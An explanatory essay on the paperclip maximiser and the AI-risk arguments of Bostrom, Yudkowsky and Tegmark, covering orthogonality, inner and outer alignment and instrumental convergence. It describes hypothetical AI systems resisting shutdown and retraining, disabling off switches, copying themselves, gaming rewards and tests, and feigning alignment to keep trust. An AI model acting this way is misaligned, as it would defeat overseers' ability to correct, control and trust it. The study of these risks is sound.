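# The paperclip maximiser and the AI risk advocacy of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark

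## What the paperclip scenario says and where it came from

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligent machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It destroys humanity because people could get in its way and because their bodies and planet are raw material. Since 2003, writers on artificial intelligence have used the story to argue that a very capable machine could be fatal without malice.

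The version most people repeat goes back to Nick Bostrom's six-page conference paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which mentions paperclips in two places. The first is a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. Bostrom wrote there that a machine might have serving humanity as its highest goal and no urge to rebel. It might also have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would then "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

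Two pages later, Bostrom explained why he expected resistance. An agent weighs its options by its current goals, including the option of changing its top goal. A machine that gave up the goal of making paperclips would make fewer of them, so the change is a bad idea by its current standard. Bostrom offered this mainly as reassurance, since by the same reasoning a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately make itself unfriendly. He limited the point to machines with a definite goal structure and one identifiable top goal, and noted that humans may not have a top goal at all.

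Bostrom returns to paperclips near the end, where he asks whether people should speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He then describes a subtler failure, a world that people today might judge desirable but in which something essential to human life has been permanently lost. He says little about how competent programmers would make such a mistake and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He closes by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help against other dangers.

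Bostrom did not spell out in that passage what would happen to the people on Earth, but he did eleven years later in an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014). He said the machine would get rid of humans because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because it could make paperclips out of the atoms in their bodies.

### The three advocates

Bostrom, a philosopher born in Sweden in 1973, founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the case at length and brought it to a wide audience. Oxford closed the institute in 2024. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai (2025) quoted Bostrom as saying of AI progress, "It's all happening now".

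Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher and writer who founded the discussion site LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can We Survive AI?*, they explained to Sam Harris (2025) why they believe superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity.

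Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He did not help invent the paperclip story. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) explained the same kind of risk to general readers, and in 2023 his institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments.

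### Who thought of the paperclips

Journalists usually credit Bostrom with the paperclip maximiser. Chen (2014) wrote in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom created the thought experiment, and *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of a 2025 book by Tom Ough, also credits him. When Harris asked Yudkowsky about the origin, in a conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom.

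In the written record, Yudkowsky's paperclip example predates Bostrom's by about five months. On 11 March 2003 he posted a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, in which he worried about hostile AIs that would be nothing but "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Nobody has produced an earlier example. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. Archived copies of his homepage show that the paper was added between 29 July and 5 August.

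That shows who used the image in public first, but not who thought of it. Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, perhaps months before, so the two men may have been writing at about the same time. Yudkowsky's message mentions the paperclips in passing, without explanation, as if his readers might already know what he meant. He believes that he wrote an earlier and fuller version, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no such message seems to have turned up. Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's work, since his paper cites Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design study for a benevolent machine, but he credited nobody for the paperclips. In February 2004 Yudkowsky wrote "making lots of paperclips" to another mailing list, SL4, again without explaining the phrase. One version of the Alignment Forum's entry *paperclip maximizer* traced the idea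 to conversations between the two men in about 2003, and a later version named Yudkowsky alone. The safest reading is that Yudkowsky made the first known mention and Bostrom wrote the first known scenario.

An older exchange reveals more about the idea behind the scenario. In December 1998 Bostrom wrote to Yudkowsky that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise what is good and still not care to act on it, so people should build strong moral drives into such machines. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted an AI that would seek out the correct moral answers for itself, and he thought it would be immoral to ensure it was kind to humans. He also saw how a fixed goal could go wrong. A machine told to value human survival, with "human" defined too rigidly, might keep people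 alive for billions of years while forbidding them even to relieve their boredom.

Bostrom was the first, in this correspondence at least, to suggest that great intelligence might not bring good motives. Yudkowsky later came to agree. In the MIRI transcript, he recalled inventing the paperclip example to answer someone who thought that humans should not constrain minds smarter than themselves, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument himself in 1998.

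The two also disagree on how anyone would come to build the machine, though it is the same in both of their stories. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had feared an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning a measure of its goals that nobody chose, which happens to be highest for tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. Retellings then turned this into an AI that runs a paperclip factory and takes over the universe, which he regards as a distortion. Bostrom's 2003 text has no factory manager either, and its factories come later, as a result of the AI's goal. Yudkowsky's version describes what researchers now call an inner alignment failure, in which training leaves a system with a goal other than the one it was trained towards. Bostrom's version, in which programmers botch the design of the goal system, better fits an outer alignment failure, where the makers give the system the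 wrong goal. LessWrong's entry on the subject is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* to mark the difference.

### Why paperclips

According to the *Squiggle Maximizer* entry, making paperclips suits the thought experiment because it is very unlikely that anyone would give a machine that goal, and because the goal carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. With a nobler goal, a reader may start to wonder whether the result would justify the harm.

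Yudkowsky also chose paperclips because, as he told Harris, they stand for "something that is worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". Even someone open to strange forms of value, including forms that humans cannot yet understand, would find a paperclip pointless. This blocks the reply that a superintelligence might know better than people what is worth having. According to Chen, Bostrom was arguing against the habit of picturing such a machine as a clever human, or as a weapon that some hostile organisation has programmed for conquest.

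Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear a wide class of outcomes in which a powerful system pursues something that has no value to anybody, and the paperclips stand in for whatever that turns out to be. Neither man offers the story as a literal forecast. Bostrom has said that he does not expect the scenario itself to happen, and Yudkowsky said that the people at Google are "not dumb enough" to give an AI such an order. The objection that no company would order such a machine therefore does not answer either of them.

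### The terms of the argument

In 2003 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no single person could, but they are not unified enough to count as one intellect (one cannot hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example).

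In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI.

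A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only because it helps with a final goal. The paperclip maximiser's only final goal is to make paperclips. It may also try to become more intelligent, collect metal or keep its power supply running, but it would drop any of these goals as soon as they stopped helping it make paperclips.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Most misalignment is a nuisance at worst. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's flawed utopia falls into the second category, even though everyone in it survives.

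A threat model describes what causes a harm, by which steps and under which conditions, so that people can decide what to guard against. The term comes from computer security. A story can illustrate one possibility vividly and still be a poor threat model, because it may direct attention to the wrong place.

### Six premises

Taken apart, the argument has six steps.

1. People can build a superintelligence.
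2. A superintelligence could have a final goal of no human worth.
3. The people who make it may well give it such a goal, without meaning to.
4. Such a goal gives the machine reason to seek power and to resist correction.
5. The machine pursues the goal without limit.
6. The machine can overpower humanity.

If all six hold, humanity loses its future to something like paperclips.

Even critics tend to grant the possibility in premise 1. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a hostile talk on Bostrom's book, begins its list of his premises with the observation that thinking minds exist. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also points out that the leading AI companies say they aim to build systems able to do anything a human can do. Premise 2 follows from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Premise 4 rests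 on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Premise 5 is easy to overlook because the word "maximiser" already implies it, but the story would be different if the machine wanted only a thousand paperclips and then stopped.

Yudkowsky's own list is a useful check on this one. In March 2016 he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of four statements Caplan denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky took to include the claim that AIs "are not automatically nice". The second was instrumental convergence, and the third was that AIs could gain capability very fast or end up far ahead of humans. The fourth, his conclusion, was that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to solve.

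Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and fully accepted instrumental convergence, but he rejected the claim about rapid gains and the conclusion. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. He wrote that the conclusion would follow only if Yudkowsky replaced his first statement with the stronger claim that "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found even that plausible, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose, and it frightened him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

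His repair is essentially premise 3, which has no separate entry in Yudkowsky's list. Showing that a machine could have a worthless goal doesn't show that its makers may well give it one. That depends on how often engineering goes wrong, which reasoning about possible minds can't settle. One of Caplan's readers saw a way to narrow the gap. If nearly every goal leads a machine to grab resources and hide its intentions, as Caplan had agreed, then dangerous machines look easy to make by accident. This is a fair point, but it works only if ordinary engineering mistakes leave a machine with the kind of open-ended goal that instrumental convergence is about.

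Yudkowsky agreed in a comment beneath Caplan's post that "possibility" means nothing here and that "only probabilities matter". He then asked which of three things Caplan believed: that a paperclip maximiser smarter than humans would not be dangerous, that such machines will never become much smarter than humans, or that nobody will build one except on purpose. The first belief contradicts one of premises 4 to 6, the second is a doubt about how far machine intelligence will go, and the third contradicts premise 3.

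Each premise widens the gap between "could" and "will probably", because the chance that all six hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Another of Caplan's readers gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements even odds, got about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. The odds were guesses, and most people would not board an aircraft with a 6% chance of crashing. Six premises at 50% each give less than 2%, while six at 90% each give 53%, so people who agree on the logic can still disagree widely about the risk.

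## Could a very intelligent machine have a worthless goal, and how would it get one?

Premises 2 and 3 need different kinds of support. Premise 2, that a superintelligence could have a final goal of no human worth, is mostly a matter for philosophy. Premise 3, that its makers may well give it such a goal without meaning to, depends on how engineers build AI systems and what tends to go wrong.

### The orthogonality thesis

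Bostrom (2012) gave premise 2 its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis proposes that a mind with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent.

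Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and his argument that a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal depends largely on this definition. Skill at planning doesn't determine which goal to plan for, so a machine that finds good plans can find them for any purpose, such as making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

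Bostrom also wanted to stop people from assuming that any highly intelligent mind would resemble a human one. Human minds are the only highly intelligent ones that people know, and they are very similar to each other. The brains of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, would look nearly identical side by side, even though the two people seem very different. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

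The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Some versions of the thesis are much stronger than others. A modest version is that such minds can exist. Armstrong argued for this in *General Purpose Intelligence*, first with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, and then with physically possible machines.

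A stronger version of the claim is that having a worthless goal doesn't make a mind any less capable. Suppose aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip. People would work out how to make vast numbers of them, and would still eat, do research and negotiate along the way. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problems, so it could be just as good at solving them.

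Bostrom did not argue for the strongest version of the orthogonality thesis, which is that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, so you could not infer anything about a machine's goals from how intelligent it is. The name he chose rather suggests this version, though, because many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

### Does intelligence bring moral insight?

Many people object that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would also see that paperclips are not worth having. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, takes this objection seriously. Other things being equal, cleverer people reason better, and that should include reasoning about ethics. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis (Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception).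 Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who draws on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that responding well to evidence and responding well to moral considerations may have a common source. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral abilities without damaging the rest of its mind.

All of this evidence comes from humans, who share a brain design and grow up among other people, so it is an unreliable guide to machines. Dung argues separately that the thesis distinguishes intelligence from final goals, and that moral reasoning can count as part of intelligence. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care what it ought to do. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to replace that goal with a better one, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003.

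Philosophers have a more careful version of the objection. It assumes that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism), that a sufficiently clever mind can discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will be motivated to do it (moral internalism). Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

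This requires two views that only a minority of specialists seem to hold together. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the true figure lower.

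*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if self-motivating moral truths exist, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. Bostrom had tried to block this conclusion by arguing that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully, or could have other desires strong enough to override the motivation those facts provide.

Dung denies that internalism can support the objection. Internalists have long had to account for amoralists, people who talk expertly about right and wrong but are unmoved by it. Most internalists accept that such people exist, but deny that they are making sincere moral judgements. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not really made a moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting". A realist could still insist that a full understanding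 of moral facts changes what a mind wants, but would then have to explain why a machine needs this kind of understanding to design factories or win wars.

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, concedes more than Dung does. He admits that his defence of the thesis is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can hold a stable paperclip goal, which would be impossible if the Tall Order were true. He doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

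Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might not spare anyone. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about a machine for which pleasure is the only good. It would have strong moral reasons to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested, as a compromise, setting aside a preserve for humanity, such as the Milky Way, and converting the rest of the accessible universe.

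### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attack the logic of the argument, which they reduce to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on a suitable reading, but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

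To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, but at a higher level. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If the argument switches from one sense of "intelligence" to the other, its conclusion does not follow.

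Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. The orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful if the word means general intelligence. If it means instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as the fact that somebody could switch it off.

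Müller and Cannon imagined a vastly improved Go program to show the difficulty. Believers in the risk suppose that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon wrote that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and his answer gives a principle for drawing the line. Noticing the off switch helps the program win at Go. The program can also evaluate whether winning at Go is a good goal, but its only standard for judging that is how many games it will win. If "negative utility" means fewer wins, it is false that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. The program rejects that claim because it is false, just as a clever mind rejects the claim that the moon is made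 of green cheese.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't give up paperclips for a worthier goal, such as preserving ecosystems. Häggström replied that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal, and it had been pursuing some other goal all along, such as making paperclips until it found something better. This reply is a little too neat, because a defender can say the same of any machine that changes its goal.

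He does allow for real changes of goal under pressure. In his example, a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems offers the paperclip maximiser a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise and permanently maintained, if it adopts the stronger AI's goal. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maximiser compares how many paperclips would exist in each case and rewrites its goal.

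Häggström's logic is stronger, but he assumes a machine with one clear final goal against which it checks everything else. He acknowledges that humans are not like that, and attributes their flexibility to confusion about what they want. A machine trained on human writing might be confused in the same way, and then its reflections could lead it to almost any conclusion. Müller and Cannon closed by cautioning that they "could well be wrong somewhere", and that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage even if their argument is right.

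### From possible to likely

None of this makes a worthless goal likely. Bostrom noted in a footnote that his thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy.

Readers often read more into the thesis than that. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises advocates who move from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "there is a substantial chance of one" or even "it is almost certain". The author informally polled 16 people, and 14 thought the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility, so the polls are thin evidence of how common the mistake is.

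Engineers don't choose a machine's goals at random, but arguments that those goals would almost certainly be fatal usually assume something like a random draw from an enormous number of possible goals, few of which leave room for humans. The same post lists ways in which intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want a machine that people can live with, and this may be no harder to build than any other kind. Or perhaps a machine can't model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. These are guesses, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule them out.

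Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. That was plausible in 2012, when people pictured programmers writing the goal in code. It is less plausible now, because developers start from a language model, which picks up a serviceable imitation of human values as it learns to predict human writing. Giving such a model the sole goal of counting sand would probably take deliberate effort.

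MIRI nevertheless holds that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". The case for that has to come from engineering.

### When the makers specify the wrong goal

Most clear examples of outer alignment failure come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned higher rewards.

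In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind were teaching a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is higher when the brick sits on another. The arm learned to flip the red brick upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

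Dung sees an analogue of the orthogonality thesis in results like these. Engineers can train a system to score highly on almost any reward they specify, including one that makes no sense as a goal. The reward corresponds to the final goal, and the system's skill corresponds to intelligence. He leaves open whether this would hold for a machine that can handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. Perhaps only some kinds of reward can produce abilities that broad.

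The brick case shows how easily a reward can miss what its designers intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. But an upside-down brick is harmless and easy to spot, and researchers can correct the reward and retrain the arm. The error would matter in the way Bostrom feared only if it stayed hidden until the system was too powerful to correct, and toy examples from 2016 and 2017 can't show how likely that is.

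### When training produces a goal nobody chose

An inner alignment failure can happen even when the reward is right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues give a clear example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests, and rewarded it for opening chests. Each chest used up a key. The training mazes had more chests than keys, so picking up every key was always a good idea. When the researchers put the agent into mazes with more keys than chests, it kept gathering keys it had no use for before it opened the last chests.

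The researchers wanted open chests and rewarded open chests. But "collect keys" and "open chests" had led to much the same behaviour in training, and the agent learned something closer to the first. It is debatable whether the agent had a goal or just a habit of walking towards keys, and in a network this small there may be no difference. The case is worrying because the agent kept its skill in the new mazes. A system that competently pursues the wrong thing is far more dangerous than one that breaks down in unfamiliar surroundings.

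Yudkowsky now says that he originally meant the paperclips to illustrate this kind of failure. His 2003 mailing-list message doesn't explain how the machine would get its goal, so it neither confirms nor contradicts him. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers instead thought the lesson was that humans had given the AI the wrong goal. LessWrong's change of name to "squiggles" avoids that reading, because nobody would ask an AI to make squiggles.

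The change makes the story harder to misread, but also harder to believe. Most people have given a careless instruction, but few have any sense of how training could leave a machine caring about molecular shapes. The example of the keys doesn't explain much, because the keys were obviously connected with the reward. Anyone who fears squiggles has to explain how a mind could drift from an ordinary by-product of training to something so pointless.

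Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system. Engineers set up a process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the system's outputs score better. The process responds only to behaviour, and many different sets of inner drives would produce the same good behaviour during training. It settles on some mixture of drives that works, which may not be the one the engineers intended. The difference stays hidden as long as the system has few options. A much more capable system has many more ways to satisfy its drives, and some of these no longer serve the original purpose.

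Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors pass on their genes, but passing on genes did not become people's chief desire. Instead, people evolved a taste for sugar and fat, a sex drive, and many other wants that used to go together with having surviving children. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and contraceptives, which separate sex from reproduction. Someone who knew only that selection favours reproduction would hardly have predicted either.

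This is their answer to the puzzle about squiggles. The human sense of taste evolved to find food, but it leads people to want sucralose once chemists can make it. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to delight its users. If the chatbot ended up wanting delighted replies rather than happy people, it might, with enough power, get more such replies from artificial conversation partners. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want, except that it would almost certainly not be what its makers intended.

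The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, that a process which selects for one thing can produce minds that want another. The keys are a small-scale example of this. But natural selection had no foresight and worked on genes, which shape a brain only loosely. Developers choose the training data, test the result, look inside the network to some extent, and train again when they dislike what they find. Dog breeding is arguably a closer comparison, since breeders selected for temperament on purpose and most dogs are fond of people.

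Humans have not drifted as far as the sucralose example suggests, either. Most people still want children and love the ones they have. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence would have far more options than humans have ever had, and that its makers may get only one chance. That is a fair reason to worry, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty on which they base their demand for a worldwide halt. Their argument also requires most of these unpredictable goals to be dangerous, which the philosopher David Thorstad and others dispute.

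### "It would know what we meant"

The most common objection to the paperclip story is that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would not misread an instruction. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, gave a well-known version in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that the story requires a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet foolish enough to cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. In his view, working out what a speaker means in context and balancing one goal against another are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

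Pinker did not dispute the orthogonality thesis. In the same book he insisted that being smart is different from wanting something, and used the point to argue that an intelligent machine need not want power. He disputed premise 3 because he thought competent engineers would not build such a thing and put it in charge of the world without testing it.

Pinker has not softened his view since. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him accusing people who worry about extinction from AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he stood by his view that most predictions of doom are preposterous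 and put the paperclip maximiser first among them.

Pinker also gave four arguments, the first about intelligence. He wrote that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

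Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that he needed only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that later models will be more so, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. He added that abilities tend to rise together in animals and AI models, so "more intelligent" is meaningful for them too. He also reminded Pinker of a 2022 debate about GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. Pinker had doubted that larger models would fix such errors. GPT-4 got the sum right, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

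Events have favoured Alexander on how capable machines can become. That supports premise 1, though, and leaves open what such a machine would want.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He began with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that story a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, ends poverty, cures most diseases, and later kills nearly everyone because people have become an obstacle. Pinker finds this far-fetched, but the objection of 2018 does not apply to it, because the machine understands exactly what people want and uses that knowledge to keep their trust.

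Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their tone suggests. In the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) pointed out that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

The standard reply to Pinker's older objection is that understanding an instruction is different from caring about it. Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book. A superintelligence with a badly written goal may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its final goal is still what they wrote, and knowing their intention doesn't change that. Similarly, biologists know that the human sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, yet they still use contraceptives.

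The reply works, but defenders who use it have to give up the version of the story that most people have heard, in which the machine is a genie that takes its orders too literally. Pinker is right about that version. His objection also means that defenders must show that training produces systems that understand what people want but don't care, and for that they have to rely on the arguments from keys and contraceptives.

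The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think that language models have made this burden much heavier. Their paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) is about programs that store their goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences and call on a language model to decide what to do next. Somebody who wants such an agent to stack a red brick on a blue one can tell it to, without having to invent a reward based on the brick's height and risk getting it wrong. The agent doesn't learn its goal from a sample of mazes either, so it can't confuse keys with chests. People can also read its plans.

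This is a strong argument about the agents of 2023, which were mostly ordinary chat models with some software around them. But the sentence stating the goal matters only because the language model acts on it, and the model learned to do so in training. As Dung points out, commercial language models go through reinforcement learning too. Since 2024 developers have used much more of it to train models on long tasks such as programming, where the reward may come from an automatic test that a model can pass without doing the job. Both the brick problem and the key problem can then arise inside the model, however clearly the goal is stated.

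Even so, language models have made it easier to specify the right goal. A current model instructed to raise a factory's output of paperclips will infer, without being told, that the owner wants to stay within the law and keep the staff alive. Before 2020, many people who worried about AI wrongly expected such unstated conditions to be among the hardest things to convey to a machine. Developers can also use a model to judge whether another model's answers fit a written description of good behaviour.

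It does much less to settle what a model ends up wanting. A model that knows what people want is equally well placed to help them and to tell its graders what they would like to hear. If one model follows instructions because it cares about them and another does so because this has always earned a reward, both will give the same helpful answers in ordinary use. They would behave differently only where following the instruction no longer earns a reward, so researchers now build tests that put current models in that position.

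## Would almost any goal lead a machine to seek power?

A worthless goal doesn't make a machine dangerous by itself. A machine that wants paperclips could make them in a shed without harming anyone. The argument for danger depends on premise 4, the claim that such a goal gives the machine reason to seek power and resist correction. This premise depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. If they do, a machine will want computers, money and a reliable power supply whether its goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer.

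### The basic drives

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and try to acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts it, whether or not the system feels anything.

Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March 2008, he warned that a carelessly designed one would stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He later reduced the argument to one sentence in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his website: if your goal is to play good chess, and better algorithms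 would help you play better, then you should try to improve your algorithms. He thinks the same logic applies to companies, insect hives and bacteria.

Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in his 2012 paper. He claimed that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Most of his later critics attack the inference, because something can be useful to an agent without being worth the trouble of getting it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

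Self-preservation is the easiest drive to understand. A paperclip maximiser makes no more paperclips once it is switched off, and a machine built to cure cancer finds no more cures, so each has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. In an example from Scientific American, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. Such a machine needs something to keep working towards its goal, but that doesn't have to be the original machine. It might therefore copy itself and scatter the copies so that losing one is less of a disaster, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). It would still usually want to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

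Bostrom explained in 2003 that a machine would keep its goals unchanged because it judges any change by the goal it has now. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer would expect fewer cures if its owners retrained it to sell advertising, so it has a reason to stop them. It would have the same reason if they were retraining it to correct a mistake.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, in which a machine might change its own goal. The machine might have an unusual goal that refers to the goal's own contents. It might delete parts of a very long goal to save memory, if it expected never to need them. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals know, because a credible threat deters attack.

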